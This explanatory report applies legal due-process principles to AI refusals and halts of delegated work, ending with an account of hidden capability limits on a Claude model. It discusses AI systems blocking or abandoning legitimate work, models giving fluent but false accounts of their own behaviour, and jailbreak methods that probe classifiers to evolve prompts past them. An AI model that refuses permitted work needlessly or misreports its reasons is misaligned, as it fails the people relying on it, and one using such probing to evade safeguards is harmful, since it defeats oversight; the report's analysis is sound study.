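# Due process for AI refusals: giving reasons, keeping records and allowing review

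## What an AI halt is and what due process asks

People and organisations hand a growing amount of work to AI systems, such as paying bills, editing databases, answering customers and booking travel. Sometimes the system stops before finishing. The model may classify the request as harmful, a safety filter may block it, or the company that supplies the model may have closed the account. Due process is the body of legal ideas about how an authority should treat people when it takes something from them. Broadly, the authority should tell them, give its reasons, hear their side and let somebody independent check the decision. Lawyers developed these ideas for governments, but the same ideas can help work out what people should receive when software stops a task they were relying on.

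### Delegated action and the ways it stops

Delegated action is work that a person or organisation, called the principal, has authorised an AI system to do on its behalf. One task can have several principals. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, uses the word for itself, the operators who build products on its programming interface, and the end users of those products. Their interests can conflict. For example, a travel company may want to make a booking that Anthropic's rules forbid, and the outcome affects the traveller either way. Other people depend on the work without being principals, such as a landlord waiting for a tenant's software to pay the rent.

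A halt is any decision by an AI system, or by automated safeguards around it, to block, narrow, pause or end delegated action. Everyday examples of each might look like this:

- Blocking: an office assistant refuses to pay a supplier's invoice because the bank details changed last week.
- Narrowing: a manager asks an agent to tidy a customer list and email everyone on it. The agent tidies the list and drafts the email, but will not send it.
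- Pausing: a shopping agent fills the basket, then waits for the buyer to confirm before it pays.
- Ending: a coding agent, halfway through moving a firm's files to a new server, abandons the job and closes the session.

Many interruptions are not halts. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, a documentation page for developers, lists seven labels for why a response stopped, and only "refusal" reflects a decision that the work should not go ahead. A response also stops when it fills the context window (the amount of text a model can handle at once) or reaches a length limit. To the person waiting for the result, a length limit can look much like a refusal. Another label, "pause_turn", means that a loop of web searches or similar steps has reached its limit, ten by default, and the work continues once the developer sends the response back.

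### Where a halt comes from

A halt can come from the model doing the work, from a separate classifier or model that checks the work, or from the provider, which can restrict the account. The information available about the reasons for a halt depends on where it came from.

When the model itself declines, it writes its refusal as ordinary text and can refer to details from the conversation and its instructions, such as a particular invoice or a changed account number. The refusal may also give little explanation. According to a passage from Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave, quoted in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* on the blog thezvi, Claude may keep its reasons for declining to itself where it deems that prudent, but should be open about not helping. A fuller explanation is not necessarily more accurate, since a language model can produce a plausible account of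 its own behaviour that does not match what caused it.

A classifier is a model that sorts requests or actions into categories, here usually "allow" and "stop". It can interrupt the working model in the middle of a sentence. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* shows that the developer then gets a refusal label, a policy category such as "cyber", and a one-sentence explanation. In the page's example, the explanation is that the request "could enable cyber harm", which restates the category without identifying the words that set off the classifier or how close the decision was. The working model may not have this information either, because the decision was made outside it. Anthropic also lists automatic input checks, including one for copyright, that reject a request with an error code before the model responds. This report groups those checks with the classifiers.

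An account restriction can be based on information outside the conversation it interrupts, such as weeks of earlier sessions, payment details, identity checks or perhaps a staff member's judgement. In that case, the model could not reliably explain the restriction if asked. A restriction also affects more than a single refusal does, since it can stop every task running under the account at once.

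Caputo (2026) argues in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that outsiders cannot meaningfully review or contest a government agency's decision unless they know both what reasons and evidence went into it and who was responsible for it. The same is true of AI refusals. A user who sees only that "the AI won't do it" knows neither, and cannot tell whether to rephrase the request, call the firm that built the product or appeal to the provider.

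### From welfare hearings to software

Six elements of due process bear on a halt. The person affected should be told that it has happened and why, and should have a chance to respond to an impartial decider. The decision should be recorded in enough detail for others to reconstruct it, and reviewed by someone with the power to change it.

Most of these elements appear in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). Twenty New York City residents had sued because officials had stopped their welfare payments or were about to. One of them, Juan DeJesus, lost his payments for refusing drug counselling, though he said he did not use drugs. At the time, officials did not have to give recipients notice or a hearing before stopping payments. The city then introduced a procedure in which a caseworker discussed any doubts with the recipient, and a supervisor had to agree that payments should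 end. It next sent the recipient a letter giving the reasons. The recipient had seven days to ask a more senior official for a review and could submit a written statement. If that official agreed with the caseworker, payments stopped at once. The recipient could still have a full hearing afterwards before an independent officer, and would get the missing money if he won.

The Court did not object to the letter. The procedure failed because recipients could not appear before the official who made the final decision or question the witnesses against them. The Court held that before payments stop, recipients must have timely notice detailing the reasons and an effective chance to present arguments and evidence in person, with a lawyer if they want one. The decision must rest solely on the legal rules and the evidence from the hearing. The decider must be impartial, must not have taken part in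 the original decision, and should state the reasons and point to the evidence behind them. The Court did not require a full opinion or a complete record at this first stage, because a full hearing would follow.

Some of the Court's reasoning applies almost unchanged to software. The Court refused to let the caseworker present the recipient's side, since the caseworker had usually gathered the facts against him. For the same reason, a model that has halted a task is a poor choice to summarise the user's objections for a reviewer. The Court also insisted that the way of responding suit the people who would use it, because many recipients could not write an effective statement. An appeal form that only a software engineer can complete would likewise be unusable for many people.

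The timing transfers less well. *Goldberg* required the hearing first, so payments continued in the meantime and the state's main risk was losing money. Justice Black objected in dissent that the government would have to go on paying people it owed nothing, often with no prospect of recovery. Letting a suspect task run on during a review could cost far more than a few welfare cheques. The majority itself acknowledged cases in which officials may act first and hold the hearing later, among them the seizure of food unfit to eat, and an agent about to delete a customer's records looks more like the bad food than the welfare payment. (In 1976 the Court turned this kind of weighing into a general test, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*.)

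*Technological Due Process* (2008), by the legal scholar Danielle Citron, describes software that ended people's Medicaid, food stamps and other benefits, often without a human decision. Citron found that the old protections still existed in law but mostly failed in practice. Two state systems had cut off benefits with no prior notice. Others sent notices that explained little, particularly where the software kept no audit trail (a log of the facts and rules behind each step). Colorado's system applied income and asset limits to breast cancer patients on Medicaid, which federal and state law did not allow. Hearing officers tended to assume that the computer was right. Courts did little about this automation bias, because they look for bias in an officer's personal connections to the parties.

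Citron proposes practical remedies. Systems should generate audit trails that record the rule applied in every small decision, the facts used, and who entered them. Hearing officers should be trained in how automated systems fail, and should explain in detail how far they relied on one. She also points out that an expert who finds a fault in the software helps every later case, a benefit that courts overlook if they weigh the expert's cost against only one person's claim.

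Her remark about airport watch lists applies to safety classifiers too. Somebody will probably study the algorithm if a terrorist gets past the screening, but probably not if it flags a four-year-old, and correcting only one kind of error biases the system. An AI provider is under similar pressure, because a dangerous request that gets through may end up in the news, while an annoyed customer whose legitimate request was blocked may never complain.

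Rane (2025), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that the problem is now of a different kind. Somebody knew the formulas behind the older scoring tools and kept them from the public, but even the developers of today's large neural networks cannot fully explain why a given input led to a given output. Forcing them to disclose everything would therefore still not provide the reason. Rane worries particularly about language models that generate explanations of their own outputs, because laypeople may accept a fluent but false explanation as the real one. She concludes that current AI cannot guarantee due process, and that nobody should use it for decisions that require due process.

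The case she documents most fully involves a tool much simpler than a neural network. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), adults with developmental disabilities challenged cuts to their state aid in Idaho, where the health department calculated budgets with a statistical tool that ran, at least in part, on a spreadsheet. The department based the tool on 733 data points after discarding more than half of its data on past participants, and it estimated that 15% of people would get too little. Participants could not work out from the notices why their budgets had fallen. The claimants won, and they also defeated the department's claim that the tool was a trade secret, so outsiders could examine how it worked. The case is good evidence of how poor notice harms people, but weaker evidence that large neural networks are beyond repair, since the Idaho tool failed for more ordinary reasons.

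The law professor Brandon Garrett is less pessimistic about technical remedies. According to Duke Law's *How to Protect Due Process Rights in the Age of AI* (2026), he wants governments to use interpretable models, in which people can see the factors and their weights, and he holds that these perform just as well as opaque ones. That may be true of predictions from structured data, such as those in his own work on pretrial supervision, but it is less clear what an interpretable version of an agent that reads email and writes code would be. For halts by such agents, it is probably safer to rely on the parts of due process that do not require seeing inside the model: the rule in force, the facts available at the time, a stored record, and a fresh review by a second decider.

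### The objection that private firms owe no due process

The constitutional guarantee of due process restrains the federal government through the Fifth Amendment and the states through the Fourteenth. In *Goldberg*, the U.S. Supreme Court treated the ending of welfare as state action. A company that declines a customer's request is not a government, nor is its software, and the customer has usually accepted terms that allow for refusals. Talk of due process could also make firms slower to stop dangerous work.

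The objection is right about constitutional law, but due process can still serve as a design standard where it is not a legal duty. Rane calls it an actual limit on government and a guideline for private action, and suggests that companies use it as a minimum checklist. Garrett, according to Duke Law, hopes that developers will one day build it into the technology. On this view, a provider gives notice and reasons because they expose mistakes. It has a legal duty to do so only where a statute creates one, as some laws do with a right to contest certain decisions. But if a public welfare office delegates its payments to an AI system and a halt cuts somebody off, the office can hardly avoid its duties under *Goldberg* by blaming the software.

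The worry that due process will slow firms down deserves more weight, because procedures do accumulate. Caputo cites the recent revision of an American air-quality standard for fine particles, which took three years to change one number and drew 700,000 public comments. Someone whose request for a limerick is blocked by a filter needs a sentence of explanation and perhaps a way to report the error, but a hearing would be absurd. Unlike a constitutional right, a design standard can be scaled down to suit the case, depending largely on how much harm the halt does.

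### Why stopping is not automatically harmless

A halt can do harm even though the system does nothing, as the welfare cases illustrate. The crucial factor for the U.S. Supreme Court was that an eligible person might lose the means to live while officials settled the dispute. That loss would also make the decision harder to contest, because someone looking for their next meal has little time to argue with a welfare office. A small firm can face a milder version of this problem if the provider restricts the account that holds the correspondence the firm needs for its appeal.

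Delegated work makes the problem worse, because often nobody is watching. In Managed Agents, Anthropic's product for delegated tasks, a refusal ends the turn and the session goes idle, according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*. This hardly matters when a developer is at the screen, but if the task is payroll and the refusal comes at two in the morning on payday, the staff go unpaid until somebody notices.

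A half-finished change can be worse than a finished one or none at all. Suppose an agent is moving customer records from an old database to a new one and stops after 6,000 of 10,000. Staff may find some customers in one database and some in the other, and new orders may go to the wrong one. Halting before the first record moved would only have delayed the work, but now someone has to repair the records, and they need to know exactly where the agent stopped.

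The people who lose a service may not be the ones who delegated the work. If a pharmacy's AI assistant stops processing repeat prescriptions, the pharmacy is the principal, but the patients go without their medicine. They may never learn that an AI system was involved, and a message on the pharmacy's dashboard won't reach them.

None of this shows that the system should have carried on. Money sent to a fraudster may never be recovered, while a late payment to a real supplier usually leads to a fee and an apology. With the prescriptions, however, a delay of a few days could be a more serious mistake than carrying on.

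## Deciding how much process a halt needs

American courts have a standard test for how much process an authority owes people before it takes something from them. As Powell explained in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), writing for the Supreme Court, a judge should consider three factors:

- the private interest that the decision affects
- the risk that the existing procedure will take it away by mistake, together with the probable value of any added safeguard
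- the government's own interest, including the money and staff time that the safeguard would cost.

The designer of an AI system has to weigh much the same things when deciding what people should get after a halt.

### How the test worked for Eldridge

Eldridge had received federal disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 the state agency that monitored his condition sent him a questionnaire, gathered medical reports, and told him by letter that it had tentatively found him no longer disabled. The letter gave reasons and offered him time to send more evidence. He disputed one of the diagnoses and said the agency already had enough evidence of his disability, but his payments stopped that summer. He could have asked for a reconsideration and then a full hearing, with back pay if he won. Instead he sued, arguing that he was owed a hearing before his benefits were cut off, as welfare recipients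 were in *Goldberg*.

The Court disagreed. Disability benefits do not depend on financial need, so a worker who loses them may have savings or family earnings, and can apply for welfare if not. The risk of error also seemed lower than in *Goldberg*, because the decision depended mainly on written medical reports. Recipients could also see the evidence and respond before the cut-off. Oral hearings would therefore correct few extra mistakes. They would also be expensive, since most people would ask for one if payments continued until it took place. Powell added that financial cost alone should not settle the matter.

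The Court accepted that more than a year could pass between the cut-off and a decision after a hearing. Justice Brennan pointed out in dissent that the Eldridges had meanwhile lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and that the whole family was sleeping in one bed, hardships that back pay would not have reversed.

The parties also disagreed about how often officials were wrong. The reversal rate was 58.6% for reconsideration decisions that people appealed, but 3.3% overall. An AI provider could choose between similar figures. The reversal rate among appeals may be high because only people with strong cases appeal, and the overall rate may be low because hardly anyone does.

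Later judges turned the test into arithmetic. In *Sutton v. City of Milwaukee* (1982), Posner multiplied the value of what a person might lose by the probability of losing it through an official mistake, and compared the result with the cost of the safeguard. He thought real numbers would rarely be available, but he used some in *Van Harken v. City of Chicago* (1997), when he considered whether the officer who wrote a parking ticket had to attend the hearing. The average fine was $55. He supposed that the officer's presence would cut the chance of a wrong finding from 5% to 2.5%. That made it worth $55 × 0.025, or $1.38, to an innocent motorist, while each appearance would take an officer about two hours.

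In the Chicago case, Posner multiplied the drop in the error rate rather than the error rate itself. This matters for AI halts because, even if a classifier is wrong very often, an appeal is worth nothing when the reviewer sees only the same one-line label and so reaches the same answer.

### Questions for a designer

*Can the halt be undone?* If a reviewer lifts a block on a draft report after an hour, the user has lost an hour, but if the report was a bid and the deadline has passed, lifting the block achieves nothing. This question and the next one correspond to Powell's private-interest factor.

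Powell looked at what else disabled workers could live on. When an AI halts work, the equivalent question is whether the people who bear the delay have another way to get the work done. A user who has a second tool, or a colleague who can take over, loses much less than a shop that runs all its orders through one account. The shop's customers and suppliers may have no alternative.

*How often is the system wrong, and would a review catch the errors?* Powell judged the risk of error across typical cases, so the useful figure is the error rate for a type of halt, such as halts over changed bank details, rather than for the whole product. Giving good reasons can also reduce errors. Caputo notes that an individual explanation helps people spot an agency's mistake and keeps an appeal focused on the point in dispute.

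Whether the action can be undone belongs with the third factor, because it determines how much harm could result from letting the work continue while somebody checks. In *Mathews* the harm was benefits paid to people who were not entitled to them. An agent may do much more harm. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists emails to third parties, financial transactions, changes to live databases and code releases as irreversible actions, for which review afterwards may not be enough.

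The third factor also includes the burden of the safeguard itself. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) gives a formula for it. An automated decision costs c_A, a decision that goes to a person costs a larger amount c_H, and λ is the penalty for each mistake the agent makes on its own. The expected cost of a case is then:

c_A × (all decisions) + (c_H − c_A) × (decisions sent to a person) + λ × (mistakes by the agent alone)

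A decision is therefore worth sending to a person when the chance of a mistake, multiplied by λ, is greater than c_H − c_A. However, the formula has no penalty for the person's mistakes, and people make more mistakes when they have too much to review.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled this with 125 actions by coding agents and a simulated reviewer who is perfect up to a set number of cases and then gets steadily worse. When that capacity was 25 cases, sending 64% of the actions to the reviewer let 42% of the dangerous ones through, while sending all of them let 57% through. Turan acknowledges that the actions were deliberately difficult and that the reviewer's decline was assumed, so the percentages are a poor guide to real offices. The model does show why a designer has to account for the limited capacity of human reviewers.

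Some of the burden is avoidable. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) subtracts a penalty for taking up the user's attention from the agent's reward for finishing the task, so a question is worth asking only if it helps enough to outweigh the penalty. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) finds that the best policy for an agent missing a piece of information is to search until a set number of attempts have failed, and then ask. If asking is only a small burden, the agent should ask at once and keep searching while it waits.

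The timing of a check also affects how long a task takes. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 48 people supervised agents and repaired the agents' mistakes. They finished 13.54% faster with confirmations at points a model chose during the task than with a single confirmation at the end, and 81% preferred the confirmations during the task.

### An invented case: the Friday invoice

This case and all its numbers are invented. An agent is due to pay a supplier's invoice for €40,000 on a Friday. The supplier's bank details changed two days ago, and the chance that a fraudster changed them is 5%. If the invoice is genuine, paying late costs €500 a day. The agent has three options:

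- Pay at once. The expected loss is 0.05 × €40,000, or €2,000.
- Block until Monday, when staff will certainly discover any fraud. The late cost arises only if the invoice is genuine, so the expected loss is 0.95 × 3 × €500, or €1,425.
- Pause for two hours while somebody calls the supplier. The call costs €50 and misses one fraud in ten, so the expected loss is €50 + 0.05 × 0.1 × €40,000, or €250. A genuine supplier still gets its money on Friday.

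The call-back is much the cheapest, but the ranking depends on the chance of fraud:

| Chance of fraud | Pay at once | Call back | Block until Monday |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | €40 | €54 | €1,499 |
| 5% | €2,000 | €250 | €1,425 |
| 30% | €12,000 | €1,250 | €1,050 |

Let *p* be the chance of fraud. Blocking costs 1,500 × (1 − *p*) and the call-back costs 50 + 4,000 × *p*, so the two are equal when *p* is 1,450 ÷ 5,500, or about 26%. Above that, blocking is cheaper because the frauds that the call would miss cost more than the delay. Paying at once is cheapest when the chance of fraud is below about 0.14%.

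The result also depends on how reliably the call detects fraud. At a 5% chance of fraud, calling back is better than blocking as long as the call misses fewer than about 69% of frauds, so even a fairly careless call can be the better choice. But if the caller uses a phone number from the email that announced the new bank details, the fraudster may answer. A call that misses every fraud costs €2,050, which is worse than not calling, so the phone number should come from the signed contract or an earlier invoice.

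While a payment is held, the agent can pay everyone else. *AI Agents Under EU Law* recommends suspending only the steps that depend on the held action and checking those steps against current information before they run.

### Three levels of process

A short message and a chance to retry are enough when the user can undo the halt within minutes and nobody else loses much. For example, if an assistant refuses to search for a medical term, it can tell the user what it stopped and how to rephrase the request. In the Chicago parking case, Posner wrote that "the less process is due" when less is at stake. The provider still has to look for mistaken halts itself, since few people will complain about losing a minute.

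Written reasons with quick review suit halts that cost real money or affect other people, if a reviewer can act before most of the loss occurs. In the invoice case, for example, the agent should tell the accounts team that the bank details changed on Wednesday, that it has not confirmed the change with the supplier, and that somebody needs to call before the bank's Friday cut-off.

It should be easy to get this kind of review. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) separates the evidence needed to trigger a review from the evidence needed to overturn the decision. An old letter in which the supplier mentions a plan to change banks might justify an immediate call, but not sending €40,000. The review also needs a deadline. *The Contestability Gap*, a tianpan.co blog post for software engineers, warns that an appeal without one "quietly dies in a backlog".

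A halt needs full reasons and a formal appeal when it lasts, affects many tasks at once, or threatens somebody's livelihood or access to an essential service. Suspending an account that a business relies on is an example. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) suggests that a private company could have an internal appeal unit, separate from the people who made the decision, with an outside ombudsman, tribunal or regulator above it. The appeal has to be worth making. In Chicago, motorists could challenge a fine in court, but the fine was at most $100 and filing cost $200, and Posner called that remedy illusory.

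A halt can move from one level to another. If three retries fail and a deadline is approaching, the user needs a reviewer rather than another chance to rephrase. A pause that nobody has resolved after two weeks is in effect a suspension. The level should also depend on the system's record. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends matching human approval of agents' actions to risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and relaxing it once agents have proved reliable. By the same logic, if a classifier often halts legitimate work of a certain type, its halts of that work should get more review.

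### Review before or after the halt

In the Milwaukee case, car owners wanted notice and a hearing before the city towed an illegally parked car. Posner rejected this because the car would be gone by the time the owner got the notice. The city accepted that it could warn the owners of abandoned cars first, since nobody was about to move those cars.

An AI system may likewise halt first when a warning would defeat the purpose, or when the halt can be undone but the action can't. The invoice meets the second condition. Halting first also gives the reviewer more power, because the review happens before the money leaves.

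Review must come before a halt when the halt would do lasting harm, the work can safely continue for a while, and a warning would not help anyone evade the rule. Suppose a provider's software is about to close a housing charity's account because the charity's registration documents have expired. The charity uses the account to find beds for homeless families. A week's notice and a review would be very little trouble for the provider, but closing the account tonight could leave a family on the street.

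When stopping and continuing could both do lasting harm, the system needs a safe place to stop and somebody who can decide quickly. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes passenger alarms on current trains, which apply the brakes at a platform but elsewhere only alert the driver. The driver can then continue to a platform, where people can get off safely.

Perez also recounts the 2013 disaster at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. Firefighters attending a fire on a parked oil train shut down its locomotive, as the railway's instructions directed. Without the engine, the air brakes slowly lost pressure, and the train rolled into the town and killed 47 people. Because stopping partway can cause harm, an agent halfway through moving a database should finish the current batch, or restore the original, before it waits for a reviewer.

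Courts have allowed governments a good deal of time for later review. Milwaukee agreed to offer a hearing within one business day, but in *City of Los Angeles v. David* (2003) the U.S. Supreme Court accepted a 27-day wait after a tow. The driver had already paid to get his car back, so he was waiting only for a refund. According to Prison Legal News' *Supreme Court Held Car Towing Hearing Delay Okay*, an earlier case about suspended public employees had allowed 30 days for a hearing and 90 for a decision.

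Such limits would be far too long for most halted tasks. A 27-day delay in paying the invented supplier's invoice would have cost €13,500. Powell repeated an older rule that people must be heard "at a meaningful time". For delegated work, that means before the loss becomes permanent.

### Does process slow urgent safety halts?

If an agent is deleting a company's backups, it should be stopped before the evidence is reviewed. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that agents can act faster than people can supervise them, and that oversight can undermine the reason for using an agent. A provider that has to justify every halt might also halt agents less often.

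The usual reply is to halt first and review soon afterwards, and aviation shows that this can work. In March 2019, after a second crash, the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX with immediate effect, before anyone had established the cause. Aircraft already in the air could complete their planned landings. Perez notes that the FAA was the last of the main regulators to act, two days after China's. It did not have to hold a hearing first, so due process can hardly explain the delay. The procedure for returning to service was more demanding, as each aircraft needed specified corrections before it could fly again.

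The reply is less convincing about what happens after the halt. When the U.S. government suspended deepwater drilling for six months after the Deepwater Horizon blowout, a court blocked the order, but the government issued another with the same effect. Perez reports that, despite the ruling, rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, permits fell by about 71%, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

An organization may also promise review without providing it in practice. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) discusses a lawsuit over food stamps that included complaints about long waits and difficulty reaching a live representative. It also cites the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, who studied disability benefits and argued that burdensome appeals reveal only a small fraction of an agency's errors. A promise to review halts "soon" therefore means little unless there are enough reviewers to keep it.

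On balance, the reply answers the worry about speed, but only if the halt leaves things in a safe state and the review happens in time. Using the three levels is a better answer to the worry about cost. Software can produce a short message almost for free, and Caputo expects AI to make individual explanations much cheaper than those written by staff. A provider can then save its reviewers for halts where their judgement might change the result.

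### Where the calculation fails

Some harms, such as a missed dose of medicine or a family sleeping in one bed, have no obvious numerical value, and whatever number one chose would largely determine the answer. In Turan's study, letting a forbidden action through counted as 50 times as bad as a false alarm. With that ratio, the policy with the lowest expected loss was to send almost everything to a human, and Turan accepts that a smaller ratio would have changed the result. For such harms, it is probably better to set a minimum in advance, whatever the expected loss, for example that a pharmacist can always reach a person the same day.

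Expected cost also doesn't show whether a company could survive the loss. A 5% chance of losing €40,000 has an expected cost of €2,000 for any company, but a large one could absorb the full loss and a small one might close. *Metis AI* (2026) argues that standard expected-value calculations give too little weight to irreversible losses, because they treat a decision as a single event and leave out the options it permanently removes. A more careful calculation could include those options, but the invoice example doesn't, and many quick estimates by designers won't either.

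The probabilities may be little more than guesses. This matters less for the invoice, where the accounts team only needs to know that the chance of fraud is between 0.14% and 26%, the range in which the call-back is the cheapest option. Poor estimates are a more serious problem when someone is trying to evade the checks. If fraudsters learn that an agent questions only bank details changed within the past week, they will wait eight days, and last year's fraud figures will no longer be a good guide.

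Finally, the person doing the sum may leave out losses that fall on others. The €500 a day covers only the payer's loss from the delay. Suppose the supplier also loses €250 a day, after any late fee it receives, because it has to borrow to pay its staff. Blocking until Monday then has an expected cost of about €2,138 for the two firms together, which is more than paying at once. The call-back is still the best choice, but a payer that had only the other two options would wrongly block the payment if it ignored the supplier's loss.

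The supplier may also be unable to object. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) notes that a company can have a complaints policy while the person complaining has no identifier for the disputed action. Giving the supplier a reference number for the held payment would take almost no effort, and its bookkeeper might be able to confirm the new bank details within minutes.

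## Telling people that a halt has happened

Notice means telling the people affected that a halt has happened and what it changes for them. It has to come before reasons and review, since nobody can question a decision they don't know about. A tenant who knows that her software stopped before paying the rent can pay by hand, ask somebody to lift the halt, or find another tool. Without notice, she will probably hear about it from the landlord, and by then she may owe a late fee.

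Some halts are obvious. The welfare recipients in *Goldberg* would have noticed a missing payment even if the city had sent no letter. But an AI system can also narrow its work by giving a worse answer than it should have, which is much harder to notice.

### From open refusal to weakened answer

Suppose an engineer asks a model to find a fault in the code that trains her company's own language model, and the provider does not want the model to help. The provider could handle the request in four ways:

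- Open refusal: the system declines and tells her so. She has no answer, but she can rephrase the request or ask a colleague.
- Visible fallback: another, often less capable, model answers, and a message tells her which one. She has something to work with and knows to check it carefully.
- Silent switch: another model answers, and nothing tells her. She may blame the first model for the second one's mistakes.
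- Deliberately weakened answer: the model she chose does answer, but the provider has changed the model or her request so that the answer is worse.

The weakened answer is the hardest to detect, because finding out which model replied would not reveal it. In *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, mkotlikov points out that a user can see a mistaken refusal and work around it, but cannot detect a mistaken silent degradation.

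Users can't rely on their own judgement of quality to notice that a system has switched models. In a comment under *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), one user describes checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper when the system moved the work to a weaker model. The work was still good, and the user would not have known about the change without the message announcing it.

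### The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use, but with extra safeguards. In its launch post, which Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes, Anthropic listed three areas where classifiers would hand a request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's outputs to train another). Anthropic promised to tell users whenever this happened.

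The post left out a fourth restriction, which appeared on page 13 of the system card, a 319-page document about the model's abilities and risks. It applied to requests "targeting frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models, such as designing the chips or the computing infrastructure that trains them. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original passage. Anthropic wrote that these safeguards would "not be visible to the user" and that Fable would not fall back to another model. They would instead make Fable less effective at the task. Anthropic named three possible methods:

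- changing the prompt before the model receives it
- using steering vectors, which shift the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction as it runs
- fine-tuning, here by training a small number of the model's parameters to alter its behaviour.

Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, or three requests in 10,000, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It explained that it did not want to speed up other developers who might build equally risky models without equivalent safeguards. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but it expected some companies to ignore them. (The restriction also protected Anthropic's own business, a conflict of interest that critics were quick to notice.)

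Objections began within hours, and Goldman (2026) collected several for Fortune in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to the best models "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". Behnam Neyshabur, who used to work at Anthropic, suggested that scientists applying AI to cancer or Alzheimer's disease would get worse help with the AI part of their work.

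Jeremy Howard of Fast AI objected that Anthropic would use its best model for frontier research while weakening it for everyone else. Announcing every halt would not resolve that objection, though it could at least partly answer Lambert's. Lambert asked in Interconnects why Anthropic had not simply used a classifier to downgrade AI research requests, as it did in the other areas.

On 10 June Anthropic told Fortune that it would make the safeguards visible, and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right." It rewrote the relevant passages of the system card the next day. Its apps would now send flagged requests about frontier development to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and its programming interface (API) would refuse them and give developers a reason. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. It kept the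 restriction itself, though Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, would have preferred it to drop the whole category.

Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) also reports that early prototypes of the hidden limits made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly. Anthropic investigated these failures as a possible sign of distress in the model, and the version it launched did not increase that apparent distress. The prototypes show that a provider may not fully control what a hidden change does. A user who got a broken answer from such a system would have had no reason to suspect the safeguard.

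### Does secrecy make a safeguard better?

According to Anthropic's account for developers, which Willison quotes, the company first chose a hidden safeguard because people can probe a visible one, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. Anthropic said a hidden safeguard could have a narrower target, so it could release the model quickly with very few false positives.

An attacker can probe a classifier by sending a prompt, seeing whether it is blocked, changing a few words and trying again. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* gives the example of boundary-point jailbreaking, a method published by the UK's AI Security Institute that uses this feedback to evolve prompts that can get a wide range of forbidden requests past Anthropic's classifiers. If the only sign of a safeguard is a slightly worse answer or a subtle bug, an automated attack gets much less feedback.

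A provider that announces each halt therefore has to block a wider range of requests, so that a small change of wording won't get a dangerous one through. This also blocks more legitimate work, and Anthropic's warning about false positives suggests that this happened to its users.

*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a long review of the system card, accepts this reasoning but still concludes that the hidden limits were worse. Its author would rather see a visible downgrade in 0.3% of cases than a hidden one in 0.03%, because people who are never affected will still worry that they are. Out of a million requests, the hidden limits would weaken about 300 answers, while the visible classifier would send 3,000 requests to Opus 4.8 and tell each user. But if users came to suspect 3% of answers, they would doubt 30,000 of them and have no way to tell which 300 Anthropic had weakened.

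The 3% is the author's illustration, not a measurement. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* offers some anecdotal support for the general point. Its author spoke to many friends in AI safety research the day after the release. Almost none could tell whether their work would trigger the limits, and they were very reluctant to use Fable. These were presumably some of the people Anthropic least wanted to hinder.

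Hidden limits also make mistakes harder to correct. When earlier classifiers blocked harmless requests, users complained, and the same author credits those complaints with making the classifiers more accurate. Users can't report a false positive if they don't know a limit was applied. The provider could also widen the restriction, and users might notice only that the model seemed worse.

It is also unclear how much security the secrecy would have added. The same author wonders why, if silent weakening resists attack so well, Anthropic did not use it for cybersecurity or biology, where misuse seems more serious. Visible classifiers can also resist attack fairly well. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, AISI's testers needed a few hours to get a single harmful answer about hacking, and two days to extend the attack to longer tasks. About 2,000 private attempts by others against Fable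 produced no universal jailbreak.

A determined rival might also learn to recognise a hidden halt. One commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* expects Chinese developers to work out the pattern within hours and treat a weakened answer like a refusal. Another doubts this, since somebody who has never seen the model at full strength has nothing to compare the answer with. Neither offers evidence, but if the first is right, hidden halts will mostly deceive people who lack the means to test for them.

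A further defence, which *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* also makes, is that every AI company limits its models in ways users can't see by training them. This is true, but everyone gets the same trained model, so users can test it and learn its weaknesses. A limit that switches on for certain requests makes such tests unreliable, because one good answer doesn't show that the next will be unaltered. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* warns that a company could aim such limits at a political party or even one person, and that outsiders would find this very hard to detect.

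On balance, the argument about probing is a good reason for a provider to keep quiet about how its classifier works, and perhaps to withhold some details of a halt it has disclosed. It is a much weaker reason to hide the halt itself. Each notice gives an attacker a little information, but the provider can restrict an account that makes repeated attempts.

### What silence does to evaluations

Independent testers need to know which system they are testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes how Fable caused them trouble even with visible fallbacks. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, recorded the switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log event and not in the answer itself, so testers had to search the logs to separate the two models' work.

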